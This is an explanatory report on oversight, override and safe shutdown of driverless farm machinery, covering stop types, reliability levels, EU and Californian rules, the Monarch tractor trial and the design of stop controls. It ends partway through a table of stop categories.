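# Human oversight, override and safe shutdown of autonomous field machinery

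## The machines, the people around them and the ways to stop them

Autonomous field machinery is farm equipment that travels and works with nobody on board. It includes tractors, combine harvesters, sprayers, fruit pickers and small robots, most of which follow a mapped route and use sensors to detect people and obstacles. These machines are already in commercial use. The Japanese manufacturer Kubota had shipped around 700 from its driverless range by 2024, according to the Government of Japan (2025).

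The driver of an ordinary tractor watches for trouble, brakes, and switches the machine off before climbing down. A machine without a driver needs a replacement for each of these acts, such as a sensor, a button on the outside of the machine, a remote link, or a rule about who may go near. Oversight means watching for trouble. An *override* is a human command that takes precedence over the machine's current or planned actions. Safe shutdown means bringing the machine to a *safe state*, in which its drive, tools, load and stored energy do not endanger anyone.

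### Three machines

A combine harvester cuts a standing crop, threshes out the grain and carries it in a tank. Kubota's *Shaping Agriculture’s Future* recounts the company's 2024 release of the DRH1200A, a combine that does this with no one in the cab while a person keeps watch. NARO's *コンバイン（普通型）*, a data sheet from Japan's national agricultural research organisation, gives its mass as 5.59 tonnes, its length as 6.4 m and its width as 3.6 m, with an 88 kW engine and a cutter bar a little over 3 m wide. Combines generally cut grain at a speed between a walk and a jog. The most dangerous parts, at the front, are the cutter bar, a row of blades close to the ground, and the reel, a turning frame of tines that sweeps the crop onto the blades. The conveyor and the threshing drum are behind them.

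Sonar or laser sensors can pick out a person on the open ground where tractors mostly work, but in ripe rice they react to the crop. Large tractors are heavier still, and the Christian Science Monitor's *Hands-free farming* describes 14-ton John Deere models that plough with no one in the cab or even watching nearby.

The second example is a research machine from New Zealand. *Robots for Kiwifruit Harvesting and Pollination* (Bell, 2019) describes a wheeled platform that carries either picking arms or pollen-spraying booms through kiwifruit orchards. It weighs 1.9 tonnes fully loaded and operates at up to 3 m/s, about the pace of a steady run. It is 2.2 m wide and has to work in rows as narrow as 5 m, which leaves 1.4 m on either side if it stays in the middle. The platform, arms and booms can all hit or crush a person.

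The third machine is much lighter. The Mendocino Voice (2026) reported on six Thorvald robots, made by Saga Robotics, that work after dark in 200 acres of organic vineyard in northern California. Each weighs about 900 pounds (410 kg), roughly a tenth as much as a tractor and spray rig, and carries banks of UV-C lamps, whose short-wave ultraviolet light damages the DNA of mildew on the vines. The newspaper doesn't give the robots' speed, but they can't move too fast for the treatment to work, because the dose a leaf receives depends on how long the lamps shine on it. UV-C also injures human eyes and skin. A Thorvald that stops with its lamps on is therefore not in a safe state, because it exposes anyone standing beside it for longer than if it had kept moving.

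Mass and speed give a rough idea of how severe a collision would be. Kinetic energy rises in proportion to mass and with the square of speed, so the kiwifruit platform carries about 8.6 kJ at 3 m/s and 1.9 kJ at the 1.4 m/s it reaches while pollinating. A Thorvald moving at 1.4 m/s would carry 0.4 kJ. These figures are little help in judging the risk of crushing, because a heavy machine can kill someone by pinning them against a post even at a crawl.

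### One job, from mapping to parking

Kubota (2026) has announced a driverless tractor that a user can monitor from somewhere else. It will go on sale in April 2027, in Japan only. Its predecessors need a person close by for the whole job. Before the tractor's first job in a field, the user drives it around the outermost edge so that it can store a map. NARO's data sheet for tractors, *農用トラクター(乗用型）*, describes the next steps for an earlier model. The user checks the sensors and enters the work settings, including the size of the implement. The software plots a route, and the user climbs down and starts the job with a remote control.

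From there the tractor drives to its starting point and works along the route, turning at the ends. Kubota's new model has five cameras for detecting people and five radars for obstacles, and it halts at once if either detects something. The user gets an alert on a tablet, views the surroundings through it and, if there seems to be no danger, sends a restart command. When the route is complete, somebody still has to park the tractor by lowering the implement to the ground, setting the brake, stopping the engine and taking the key.

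A combine needs more manual operation at the start because it needs room to turn. According to MAFF, Japan's agriculture ministry, a person drives Kubota's combine for the outermost lap of the field, and the machine takes over from the second lap while someone watches from the field's edge. *Development of an Unmanned Autonomous Combine Harvester*, an account by Kubota engineers for the Japan Society of Mechanical Engineers, adds that a laser scanner measures the earth banks around the field during the manual lap.

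In both jobs, the person does most of their work before the machine sets off and after it has stopped. While it is moving, the machine reacts first if a child is in the way. The remote restart deserves the most scrutiny because it is the only point where a person who may be kilometres away declares the ground clear.

John Deere's arrangement is similar, according to *The rise of the autonomous farm*, a TechRadar article by a Deere employee that gives the company's view. The farmer positions the machine, starts it through an app, watches live video, adjusts settings such as speed and responds to notifications.

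### Who is who

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), a machinery law that applies from 20 January 2027, defines separate terms for people who would all be called operators in everyday speech. An *operator* is anyone who installs, operates, adjusts, maintains, cleans, repairs or moves the machine, so a mechanic counts. A *driver* is an operator responsible for the machine's movement, whether riding on it, walking with it or guiding it by remote control. A *supervisor* is the person responsible for watching over a machine in autonomous mode, usually from a distance and not continuously. The *supervisory function* is the remote link that brings the supervisor information and alerts and carries a limited set of orders back to the machine.

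A *bystander* is anyone near the machine who does not control it, such as a picker in the next row, a walker or a child. The Regulation also uses the term *exposed person* for anyone wholly or partly inside a danger zone, whatever their role. One farmer can have most of these roles in a morning, as driver while mapping the field, supervisor during a coffee break, then operator and exposed person while pulling straw out of the header (the cutting unit at the front).

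Remote control and autonomous mode are easy to confuse because the seat is empty in both. Under *remote control*, a driver directs the movement the whole time and is responsible for noticing the child. The Regulation requires such a machine to stop automatically if the driver loses control or an expected signal doesn't arrive in time. In *autonomous mode*, the machine carries out its own safety functions while travelling and working, without constant action by a person. A *safety function* is one whose failure could increase the risk of harm, such as braking when a sensor detects someone. A supervisor may order the machine to stop, start or move to a safe position, but its control system must keep performing the safety functions while carrying out the order. The remote speed adjustment in Deere's app is not among these orders, whether or not the Regulation covers the tractor in question.

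The first part of the international standard for these machines, ISO's *Agricultural machinery and tractors* (2024), defines autonomous mode as one in which the machine performs its tasks without operator interaction. Setting the machine up beforehand does not count as interaction. ISO also specifies that "autonomous" describes a combination of functions and modes, not a level or category of machine. The Kubota combine is semi-autonomous under these definitions because a person drives the first lap. When assessing a machine, it is more useful to ask which mode it is in at a given moment than what type of machine it is.

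Angela Godwin, the county's agricultural commissioner, told The Mendocino Voice that the Thorvald robots are "designed to run without a driver", but for now a person in the field controls them. How the person and the robot divide the monitoring matters more for safety than whether a driver is on board. It also matters legally, because some jurisdictions still require a person at the controls.

### Five things that pass for "shutdown"

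People use "shut it down" to mean five different acts. Confusing them is most dangerous when someone is about to reach into the machine, for example to clear a blocked harvester.

Suppose a driverless combine runs into rain-flattened rice, and wet straw builds up in front of the conveyor. The supervisor sees it on the tablet and presses stop. This is a *normal stop*, a controlled stop used in ordinary operation. Under the Regulation, a stop control has priority over the start controls, and once the hazardous parts are still, the machine must cut the energy supply to the actuators that drive them. The Regulation also allows an *operational stop*, which looks the same from the edge of the field but keeps the energy on when the work requires it. The control system must then monitor the standstill and maintain it.

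The straw seems to have shaken loose, so the supervisor restarts the machine. A few metres on, a farm worker steps out of the standing rice, the cameras detect her, and the combine halts. This is a *protective stop*, which the machine makes by itself when a sensor or monitor detects a hazard or a fault. Conditions other than a person nearby can also trigger one. NARO's *コンバイン（普通型）* lists several for an earlier Kubota combine with a driver on board. That machine stops automatically when the cab door opens, ten seconds after the seat belt comes undone, when it tilts past 15 degrees or stays at 10 degrees or more for three seconds, and when satellite positioning degrades.

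A protective stop can end suddenly. The engine may still be running, and the Regulation lets a machine in automatic mode restart without human intervention if this creates no hazard. The worker assumes the machine is safe because the header is silent. She walks round to the front and reaches for the wad just as the supervisor, whose screen does not show that corner, sends a restart. A colleague hits the red button on the side of the combine.

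That is an *emergency stop*, which a person triggers to avert actual or impending danger. It stays in effect until somebody deliberately resets it, and under the Regulation the reset may permit a restart but must not cause one. The stop has probably saved her hand, but the header is still not safe to work on. Hydraulic pressure may still be holding it up, and the jammed straw may be keeping a belt or shaft under tension that will release when she pulls. Anyone can also reset the button while she is bending down.

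Clearing the wad by hand requires *isolation*, which means cutting off and locking out every energy source. The worker, or preferably a trained mechanic, stops the engine, locks the isolator, releases stored pressure and props up the header. Whoever clears the wad keeps the key, so no one can start the machine on site or from the supervisor's tablet. The Regulation requires isolators to be lockable wherever reconnection could endanger someone. It also requires a safe way to dissipate any remaining energy. Where blockages are likely despite precautions, the maker must also provide, when appropriate, the devices and tools for clearing them safely.

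After clearing the straw, the mechanic finds the threshing drum cracked beyond sensible repair, and the owner decides to scrap the combine. *Decommissioning* means taking a machine permanently out of use. Locking it up is not enough, because the battery still holds charge, the tank still holds fuel, the remote link may still accept a login, and the field maps and camera recordings are still in memory. These all need to be dealt with before the machine goes to a breaker or, worse, to a buyer who gets it running again. The Regulation counts disabling and scrapping as part of a machine's lifetime, so the maker has to consider them at the design stage.

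### How reliable a stop has to be

No stop works every time, so somebody has to decide how often failure is tolerable. They do this through *risk assessment*. The Regulation defines risk as a combination of the probability of an injury and its severity. The maker first sets out the limits of the machine, including *foreseeable misuse*, which is use the maker did not intend but can expect from ordinary human behaviour. The maker then identifies the hazards, estimates the risk of each and decides whether it needs reducing. Design changes that remove the hazard come first, then protective devices, then warnings. For the kiwifruit platform, Bell considered removing hazards by making the robot smaller, lighter and slower, but set this aside because the project's machine was already large. The platform therefore had to rely on sensors and controls, which left the question of how dependable they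 had to be.

ISO 13849-1, a general standard for the safety-related parts of control systems, answers with a *performance level*, a grade from a to e for how reliably a control system carries out a safety function. Level d allows fewer than one dangerous failure in a million hours of operation, and level e fewer than one in ten million. To find the level required, the assessor answers three questions: how serious the injury could be, how often people are exposed, and whether they could get out of the way. Slight injuries never lead above level c. Serious ones give the following:

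| Exposure to the hazard | Chance of avoiding harm | Required level |
|---|---|---|
| Seldom | Possible | c |
| Seldom | Scarcely possible | d |
| Frequent | Possible | d |
| Frequent | Scarcely possible | e |

Bell answered these questions twice for a single hazard, the moving platform hitting a person, first for the research trials and then for a commercial orchard at harvest. In both settings crushing would be a serious injury and people would often be nearby, so only the third answer changed. In the trials, those present would tend to keep their distance from a fairly slow machine, and the open orchard gave them several ways to escape, so avoidance was possible and the result was d. On a commercial orchard, untrained and curious people might walk up to a robot whose movements they could not predict. Bell judged avoidance scarcely possible there, and the result was e.

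The robot had the same mass and top speed in both assessments. The required level therefore depends on the setting as well as the machine, and a maker who quotes a level without describing the setting tells a buyer little. The answers in each assessment are also judgements. Another assessor might doubt that people keep their distance from an unfamiliar machine, even during trials. The grade covers the reliability of the control system and does not by itself show that a camera will recognise someone crouching in the crop.

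Bell used the 2015 edition of the standard. A new assessment should start from the 2023 edition and ISO 25119, a counterpart written for tractors and farm machinery, because ISO's 2024 standard for autonomous farm machines refers to both.

The table also shows that the required level falls from e to d, with no change to the hardware, if the farm keeps people out while the robot works, because their exposure drops from frequent to seldom. Bell therefore recommended serious thought about limiting people's exposure. The lower level depends on people staying away. Bell suggested that the robot log the pedestrians it detects so that its developers could check this assumption against what happens in the orchard.

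## Which legal requirements apply, and whether a person must be at the controls

Driverless farm machinery is subject to both product law, which governs what a maker may sell, and workplace law, which governs how an employer may use it. Complying with one does not ensure compliance with the other. The EU's new rules are mostly product law, while the long dispute in California concerns workplace law. Keeping people out of a field lowers the performance level a machine needs, and in California it can also determine whether the machine may run without a driver.

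An assessor can find the rules for a particular machine by asking these questions in order:

1. Where will it work? In California, an employer needs an operator at the controls, a field with no workers near the machine, or a *variance*, which is official permission to depart from a rule. US federal law has no such requirement. Japan has ministry guidelines, and Britain and Australia have codes of practice. For the EU, go on to the next question.
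2. Is it a tractor under Regulation (EU) No 167/2013, the EU's approval law for farm vehicles? If so, that law governs the tractor itself, and machinery law governs only the equipment attached to it.
3. If it is any other machine, when did somebody first supply it in the EU? Before 20 January 2027, Directive 2006/42/EC applies. From that date, Regulation (EU) 2023/1230 does.
4. Has anyone altered it since, in a way the maker did not plan? A big enough change can bring an old machine under the new law.
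5. Does an AI system carry out a safety function? If so, further requirements are due by 2 August 2028.
6. What does national workplace law add? EU product law leaves member states free to protect the people who work with machinery.

### Machinery in the EU, before and after 20 January 2027

Directive 2006/42/EC takes effect through each member state's national laws. Regulation (EU) 2023/1230, the Machinery Regulation, replaces it and applies directly throughout the EU. EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026), an explainer from a French organisation concerned with occupational risks, describes the regulation as better suited to new technologies because it covers software, autonomous systems and cybersecurity.

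Whether the Regulation applies depends on when the individual machine was first supplied on the EU market, under its definitions. The supply can be paid or free, but it must be part of a commercial activity. The Regulation therefore covers a combine from a 2025 model range that first reaches an EU dealer or farmer in March 2027. It also covers a used combine that a dealer imports from Japan in 2028, because nobody has supplied that machine in the EU before. A machine first supplied in the EU in 2026 does not come under the Regulation just because a farmer resells it in 2028.

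Under the Machinery Regulation, anyone who makes a robot and puts it to work on their own farm counts as its manufacturer. The research exemption covers only machines specially designed for temporary use in laboratories, so a prototype used in an orchard, like the New Zealand kiwifruit platform, probably would not qualify for it in Europe. At field days, a maker may exhibit a machine that does not comply if a visible sign makes this clear, but must protect the people present during a demonstration.

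An old machine can also come under the new law through a *substantial modification*. The Machinery Regulation defines this as a physical or digital change, made after sale or first use, that the manufacturer did not foresee or plan and that creates a hazard or increases a risk. The change must also make it necessary to add either guards or protective devices that require changes to the safety control system, or measures to keep the machine stable and strong enough. Fitting a driverless kit to an ordinary combine would probably qualify, because the combine then needs sensors connected to its brakes to detect what the driver would have seen. A software update that the manufacturer had planned would not qualify. Whoever carries out a substantial modification takes on the manufacturer's duties, so a farmer who orders such a kit should make sure the contract states who has those duties.

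The Regulation does not require a person at the controls. It provides for machines in autonomous mode with a supervisor, who uses the supervisory function to oversee them. Member states may make their own rules to protect people who install or use machinery, as long as those rules do not allow machines to be modified in ways that conflict with the Regulation. A machine's CE marking, the maker's sign that it meets EU product law, therefore does not establish that an employer may run it without a driver.

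### Driverless tractors fall under a different law

The Machinery Regulation excludes agricultural and forestry tractors that come under Regulation 167/2013, along with their systems and components. The exclusion does not distinguish between tractors with and without a driver. The Machinery Regulation still covers machinery mounted on a tractor and equipment that an operator attaches to give the tractor a new function. A driverless tractor with a sprayer is therefore subject to both laws, with the Machinery Regulation covering hazards from the sprayer, such as its boom striking a picker, and Regulation 167/2013 covering hazards from the tractor, such as its wheels running a picker over.

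The EU's detailed requirements for autonomous mode and supervisors are in the Machinery Regulation. Regulation 167/2013, which governs tractor approval, is written for vehicles with a driver and covers subjects such as the driving seat and the driver's exposure to noise. EU approval of a tractor is therefore weak evidence that anyone has assessed its person detection or remote restart. A buyer should ask for that assessment separately, and can use the Machinery Regulation as a benchmark even where it does not bind the maker.

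Some machines that farmers would call tractors may not be tractors in law. Regulation 167/2013 defines a tractor by its pulling power, its design for work with implements and a maximum design speed of at least 6 km/h. A slow robot that carries its own lamps or picking arms may fall outside this definition and so be covered by the Machinery Regulation instead. The maker needs to settle the classification before designing the controls, because it determines which requirements the supervisor's screen and buttons have to meet.

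### How machinery left the AI Act's high-risk rules

The AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the EU's general law on artificial intelligence. It places its heaviest product requirements on *high-risk* systems, which can include AI that serves as a safety component of a machine, such as a vision system that detects people in front of a harvester. The maker of such a system faced the prospect of complying with both the AI Act and the Machinery Regulation.

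Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, changed this on 27 July 2026. An annex to the AI Act lists product laws in two sections. The high-risk rules apply directly to products in Section A. Very little of the AI Act applies to products in Section B, and the requirements have to be introduced through the product's own law. The Omnibus moved the Machinery Regulation from Section A to Section B, as explained in *What the Omnibus changed outside the AI Act*, an online commentary that reproduces the amending articles. Tractors under Regulation 167/2013 were already in Section B.

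The European Commission must now write the missing requirements into the Machinery Regulation by *delegated act*, a form of secondary law that it adopts under powers from the European Parliament and the Council. The requirements must reflect the AI Act's provisions on:

- risk management, training data and technical documentation
- logs, information for users and human oversight
- accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity
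- quality management, monitoring after sale and the reporting of serious incidents

They must apply by 2 August 2028. Parliament or the Council can block an act by objecting within two months, and either can extend that period by two months.

The argument for the change is that two laws on the same camera could overlap and be interpreted in conflicting ways. According to EUROGIP, a single manufacturer should no longer need one conformity assessment for the AI component and another for the complete machine. A single assessment also makes engineering sense for field machinery, because whether a camera detects a crouching picker early enough depends on the harvester's speed and braking distance. An assessor who looks only at the camera can't tell whether the picker is safe.

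The weakness is that the replacement rules are not yet available. EUROGIP cautions that their effectiveness will depend on what the delegated acts contain and how far they adapt the AI Act's requirements to machines. A duty to "reflect" those requirements leaves the Commission some room to soften them. The change need not cause a delay, because the AI Act's own high-risk rules for products start on the same day in August 2028. However, if the Commission is late or Parliament objects to the replacement rules, the AI Act's rules will not apply in their place.

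Before then, machines with AI must still meet the Machinery Regulation's general safety requirements, which apply to all machinery from January 2027. Until machinery has its own standards for high-risk AI, a maker can follow the harmonised standards for the AI Act, and authorities will presume that the AI also meets the machinery requirements.

### ISO 18497 and Japan's guidelines

The international standard for autonomous farm machines, ISO 18497:2024, has four parts. Part 1 covers design principles and vocabulary, part 2 systems that protect people and obstacles from the machine, part 3 autonomous operating zones, and part 4 verification and validation. The standard applies to partially automated, semi-autonomous and autonomous machines. It also covers tractors, which makes it useful where the Machinery Regulation does not apply.

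In the EU, a standard gives a *presumption of conformity* only if it is harmonised and the Commission has published its reference in the *Official Journal*. Authorities then accept that a machine built to the standard meets the legal requirements the standard covers, unless they find evidence to the contrary. Being an ISO standard is not enough, so a maker who claims the presumption for ISO 18497 should be able to produce the entry for the European edition of each part and name the law it relates to. Without an entry, the maker can still design to ISO 18497 but has to show separately how the machine satisfies the law.

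The California dispute involves the older 2018 edition. Kernazitskas (2022), a safety engineer on the staff of California's rule-making board, summarised its principles in *Petition File No. 596 Board Staff Evaluation*. The machine must detect people and obstacles, keep within its working area and check for obstacles before each movement. When something enters the hazard zone, the machine must give an alarm and go to its safe state. The 2018 edition set no specific benchmarks, such as a detection distance or a permitted rate of missed detections. Compliance therefore gave a regulator little to compare with a human driver's performance.

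Japan relies on safety guidelines for automated farm machinery, which the agriculture ministry, MAFF, has issued since 2017. The ministry asks makers to assess risks, and users to watch the machine and keep other people out of the field. Having someone watch Kubota's combine from the field's edge is consistent with this. Kubota also has a tractor that is monitored remotely, so anyone assessing it should check that the edition in force provides for remote supervision.

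### California's operator rule

In California, the Occupational Safety and Health Standards Board, whose seven members the governor appoints, writes workplace safety rules, and Cal/OSHA enforces them.

Section 3441(b) of the state's safety code requires all self-propelled farm equipment, when moving under its own power, to "have an operator stationed at the vehicular controls". Berg (2022), in *Evaluation of Petition No. 596 to amend title 8 section 3441*, a Cal/OSHA memo, traced the requirement back to about 1960 and the present wording to 1977. The operator may stand elsewhere on the vehicle if the controls are close by. The rule allows the operator to leave the vehicle only under a narrow exception, with these conditions:

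- The operator has a good view of the machine's path and of any employees nearby.
- The brake and throttle, and the steering if there is any, are within easy reach.
- The operator is no more than 10 feet (3 m) from the controls, with nothing to climb over.
- The machine travels at no more than 2 mph (3.2 km/h).

The exception covers only *furrow-guided* equipment, which follows a furrow in the soil. The Mendocino Voice described these limits without that restriction, which makes the exception seem to cover more robots than it does. The exception does not cover a vineyard robot that steers by satellite, even if it moves at walking pace with someone right beside it.

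Kernazitskas thought the rule was unclear about whether a person with a tablet counts as an operator at the controls, because an autonomous tractor's controls may be on a laptop or phone and the regulatory history does not mention such devices. Berg found no ambiguity. The exception favours Berg's reading, because there would be no need to let an operator stand 10 feet from one kind of slow machine if someone with a phone could already run any machine from the farmhouse.

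The Association of Equipment Manufacturers made the first attempt to change the rule in November 2018, with petition 571. The petition would have allowed people to operate autonomous equipment without being on the vehicle if they followed the manufacturer's instructions, so each manufacturer would in effect have written the safety conditions for its own product. Cal/OSHA found very little data on the machines' safety record and recommended denial. The Cal/OSHA Standards Board's draft decision, *Proposed Petition Decision of the Occupational Safety and Health Standards Board*, would have set up an advisory committee instead, but the Board denied the petition on 16 May 2019.

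### The Monarch trial and the second petition

Monarch Tractor, a Californian company founded in 2018, tried to supply the missing data by applying for a temporary experimental variance. Its 40-horsepower electric tractor could work with or without a driver. Cal/OSHA granted the variance in August 2021 after nineteen months of information gathering and negotiation. It covered three tractors at two vineyards for up to five years, and Berg attached the full conditions to his memo.

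The trial had three stages. In the first, a trained operator stayed on the tractor for 500 hours or a year, whichever took longer. Cal/OSHA let Monarch count 500 hours that it had run before the approval. The second stage was to last another 500 hours. The tractor could run with nobody on it while an operator elsewhere on the site had a live video feed and could stop it. The work had to include all four seasons. The third stage allowed autonomous work to continue, still with an operator on site watching the video. A single *close call*, in which someone had to move quickly out of the tractor's way, would prevent the trial from moving to the next stage.

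The conditions limited the tractor to 5 km/h in autonomous mode. It had to warn people 5 to 10 metres away in its direction of travel, brake for anyone about 2 to 5 metres away, and stop before anyone came within 7 feet (2.1 m). Workers wore high-visibility vests and had safety training. They could not nap in the field or wear headphones, except for devices they needed for work. The tractor stayed off public roads and, at one vineyard, off the slopes. After an emergency stop, the remote operator had to speak to someone beside the tractor before moving it again. This check is stricter than the one for Kubota's new model, whose user looks through the tractor's own cameras before restarting it.

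In December 2021, before the trial ended, Monarch filed petition 596 for a permanent exception to the operator rule. The proposed wording kept the trial's first two stages, the 7-foot stop, warning signs and emergency stop buttons, but left out the speed limit, the vests and the daily sensor test. The manufacturer would certify that its technology had passed, whereas Cal/OSHA made that judgement in the trial.

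The company argued that its tractor would make farm work safer because it sensed dangerous slopes and shut down before it could roll over, and because spraying without a driver kept people away from pesticides. Monarch reported 590 hours of autonomous operation, with 40,498 detections of people and no injuries. Berg agreed that the technology could improve safety if it was always reliable, but thought there was far too little data to show that it matched a human operator.

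Rough arithmetic supports his point. After *n* hours without an event, a common statistical rule puts the highest plausible rate at about 3/*n* per hour, with 95% confidence. For 590 hours, that is about one injury every 200 hours, which no farm would accept. Monarch's record was therefore consistent with either a very safe tractor or a very dangerous one. The number of people the cameras detected doesn't resolve this, because we don't know how many they missed.

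When Cal/OSHA staff visited on 17 February 2022, they found that the test field had been cleared of workers. This defeated the purpose of the trial, which was to find out whether the tractor would avoid people working around it. Berg recommended that the Board deny the petition and that Cal/OSHA revise the trial's terms.

Kernazitskas recommended an advisory committee because companies were already developing or running such machines in the state. He suggested that there could be separate rules for fields without employees, for employees at least seven feet from the tractor and for employees right beside it, which would have allowed the easier cases to go ahead first.

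The Cal/OSHA Standards Board rejected petition 596 by four votes to three on 16 June 2022, according to *FWEDA*, a Farms.com report on an equipment dealers' association that had backed Monarch. The reasons in the Board's *Proposed Petition Decision* were that rulemaking would be premature and that the existing rule was clear. The Board told its staff to follow the trial and ask for periodic updates.

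In addition to the complaints about a lack of data, several Board members objected to the absence of farmworker unions and labour groups from the trial, Agri-Pulse reported in *Cal/OSHA board blocks driverless tractors in California*. The chair at the time, David Thomas, wanted representative workers involved at some point. Two of the critics were affiliated with unions, according to Precision Farming Dealer (2022). Bryan Little of the California Farm Bureau argued in the same article that taking a person out of a hazardous situation is the best protection there is. That is a good argument where the driver is concerned, since the driver is no longer on the tractor, but the safety of workers on foot still depends on how well the machine detects them.

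### Cal/OSHA changes its position

In August 2024 Cal/OSHA officially dropped its opposition to autonomous vehicles in agriculture, according to Agri-Pulse's *Cal/OSHA board to reconsider driverless tractor ban*. The agency's memo allowed farms to use driverless vehicles only when no workers were in the zone of danger. The Farm Bureau's Little told Rice Farming that the memo had brought some clarity, but that many kinds of farm work need people around.

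For work near people, Cal/OSHA preferred to begin with machines weighing under 500 pounds (227 kg), with 20 horsepower and a top speed of 2 mph, because it considered this the best way to gather data. *Flash Report*, from the trade publication Cal-OSHA Reporter, called the conditions "likely to be impossible to meet". The Thorvald vineyard robot weighs nearly twice the 500-pound limit. Monarch's tractor had double the horsepower, and even its trial speed of 3.1 mph was over the limit.

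The limits of the permission for empty fields are also unclear. Godwin, the Mendocino County commissioner, told The Mendocino Voice that a field without employees is not a "place of employment", so Cal/OSHA has no jurisdiction there. She thinks the Thorvalds' night work fits this description, but Cal/OSHA has not confirmed her reading. If the person who controls the robots from the field is an employee, though, the field is not empty. A grower in the same position should get Cal/OSHA's answer in writing.

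### The impasse over data

In November 2024 the Board, under a new chair, Joseph Alioto, ordered its staff to convene an advisory committee and plan how to collect data. The committee, which included manufacturers, growers, unions, farmworker organisations, regulators and engineers, met three times, the last in Salinas in August 2025. According to Agri-Pulse's account of the staff report that followed, the committee found almost no figures on injuries from autonomous tractors, in California or abroad, largely because accident reports do not distinguish autonomous tractors from ordinary ones.

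The staff offered the Board four options:

| Option | What it would mean |
|---|---|
| Light machines only | Only light, low-powered, slow machines could work in fields with people |
| Supervised testing | A safety driver or a nearby observer would be present during tests, loosely as in California's rules for driverless cars |
| Approval before use | Cal/OSHA would approve any self-propelled autonomous equipment before commercial use, and users would promptly report accidents and near misses |
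| No new rule | Companies would keep applying for variances case by case |

Farm groups disliked the first three. Little told Agri-Pulse that the existing ban was absurd because it applies only to agriculture, while similar machines already work in parks and along roadsides without a rider. He doubted that Cal/OSHA, with its backlog, could approve machines one at a time. Michael Miiller of the California Association of Winegrape Growers expected hundreds of applications and asked for an interim period in which autonomous machines could run while the state collected its own data. Connie Bowen, an investor in farm technology, warned that start-ups that raise money every 18 months could not survive waiting a year or more for a permit.

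Worker representatives wanted the evidence first, and Rob Carrion, of an operating engineers' union, told the Board that information on incidents and near misses would lead to better decisions. Rice Farming noted that labour advocates have also warned of job losses, a concern that safety data would not resolve. John Shutske, an engineering professor at the University of Wisconsin-Madison, and other safety experts proposed combining sound design standards, recorders for near misses, mapped boundaries, rules for notifying workers, and a final performance review for each model that will operate near people.

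The two sides could not agree on where the data should come from. Miiller told The Mendocino Voice that the unions wanted data from Californian farms, but that existing law prevents anyone from collecting it. He had described the same problem at the committee's first meeting, according to Agri-Pulse's *California weighs benefit of standards, proxy data in autonomous agriculture*.

Miiller overstates the legal obstacle. A variance exists for this purpose, and Monarch's allowed its tractor to run among workers. Getting a variance is still a practical obstacle, though. Agreeing the terms took Monarch nineteen months, longer than the funding cycle Bowen described. By late 2025 Monarch, which has since laid off its workforce, was the only company to have gone through the process, although Agtonomy had applied. Working in empty fields is no substitute, because the tractor doesn't encounter people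 there. Data from parks and sports fields would include such encounters, but on mown grass, where a person is much easier to see than between vines.

Near misses are the best thing for a trial to measure. They happen more often than injuries, so a trial can produce useful evidence in far fewer hours, and Monarch's conditions already required the company to record them. A new trial would have to keep workers in the field and give their representatives a say in its design, neither of which Monarch's trial did.

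The Board has not yet chosen an option. The Mendocino Voice checked the Board's agendas from January to August 2026 and found no item on autonomous equipment, and the Board had given no formal notice of a new rule. The next regular meeting is on 15 October, according to the Cal/OSHA Standards Board's *September 2026 Agenda* (2026). Its *Notice of Advisory Committee Meetings* announces a first stakeholder meeting on autonomous tractors and other autonomous farm equipment, to be held online on 1 December 2026. Section 3441(b) still applies unchanged, so an employer who runs a driverless tractor among workers without a variance is violating it.

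## Designing the stop controls a person uses

The person who stops a driverless machine may be a picker standing beside it, a mechanic with a hand-held remote or a supervisor with a tablet in another village. Each only sends a signal, and the designer's choices determine how far the machine then rolls and which parts keep turning. The most detailed public rules for those choices are in Annex III of the European Union's Machinery Regulation, which can also serve as a benchmark for driverless tractors.

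### What each stop has to end

A field machine usually poses several hazards at once. It travels, its tools turn, it holds heavy parts in the air, and it may give off spray or radiation. Pressing a button doesn't end all of these hazards together, and cutting the power can make some of them worse. The designer therefore needs to write down a safe state for each part of the machine before deciding what any button does.

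| Machine | Travel | Tools, load and output | Power that may stay on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harvester on a slope | Brakes clamped without help from the engine | Cutter bar, reel and drum still; header on the ground or locked in place | Steering until the wheels stop; cooling; lights |
| Sprayer | Brakes on | Nozzles shut and not dripping; pump off; boom steady | Lights and positioning |
| Robot with lamps or lasers | Brakes on | Lamps dark or beam blocked before the wheels stop | Cameras; an indicator for the lamps |

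On a slope, a combine that loses all power can roll away unless its brakes apply themselves. The European Commission's guide to the old Directive 2006/42/EC, many of whose rules the Regulation repeats, gives the spring-applied brake as one example. Power holds this brake open, so it clamps when the power fails. According to the guide, a parking brake must also hold for as long as the machine is parked. Trapped hydraulic pressure alone cannot meet that requirement because it leaks away over hours.

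It is harder to decide what the header should do. After a normal stop, the machine can lower it to the ground so that it can't fall later. After an emergency stop, someone may be underneath, so the valves should lock the header at whatever height it has reached.

For sprayers, the Regulation requires that people can stop the application immediately from the operating positions, and that the machine loses no pesticide while the application is off. The nozzles should shut as soon as the stop signal arrives. If they shut only once the wheels have stopped, the sprayer covers several more metres of ground and sprays anyone standing there. Mist already in the air keeps drifting after the nozzles shut, so a worker who walks up to press a button on the machine may walk into it.

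A lamp or laser beam has no momentum, so it can go out while the wheels are still slowing. The Regulation limits the ultraviolet and similar radiation a machine uses for its work to levels that do not harm people, and it counts reflected laser light as well as the direct beam. UV-C is invisible, so someone beside a vineyard robot can't be sure that the lamps are off. An indicator helps only if it takes its signal from the lamp circuit, because one that repeats the "off" command will show "off" even when a stuck relay has left the lamps on.

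Heavy tools, by contrast, keep turning after the power is cut. If a threshing drum takes 10 seconds to run down, a person walking at 1.6 m/s can cover 16 m in that time, so almost anyone near the combine when it stops can reach the drum while it is still turning. Where people can reach a hazard this way, the Regulation requires its movable guard to have a lock that keeps it closed until the danger has passed. A cutter bar can't be enclosed by a locked guard because it has to be open to the crop, so the designer has to brake it or accept a longer wait for it to stop and warn people about it.

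### Three ways to cut the power

IEC 60204-1, the international standard for the electrical equipment of machines, sorts stops into three categories by what happens to the power. Designers use the same categories for hydraulic drives.

| Category | What happens to the power | Example on a field machine |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | It goes off at once, and the part coasts or a brake clamps | UV-C lamps, a laser |
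| 1 | It stays on to bring the part to a controlled halt, then goes off | Wheels on a slope, a heavy drum with powered braking |
| 2 | It stays on after the halt, and the control system holds the part still | A robot waiting at the end of a row |

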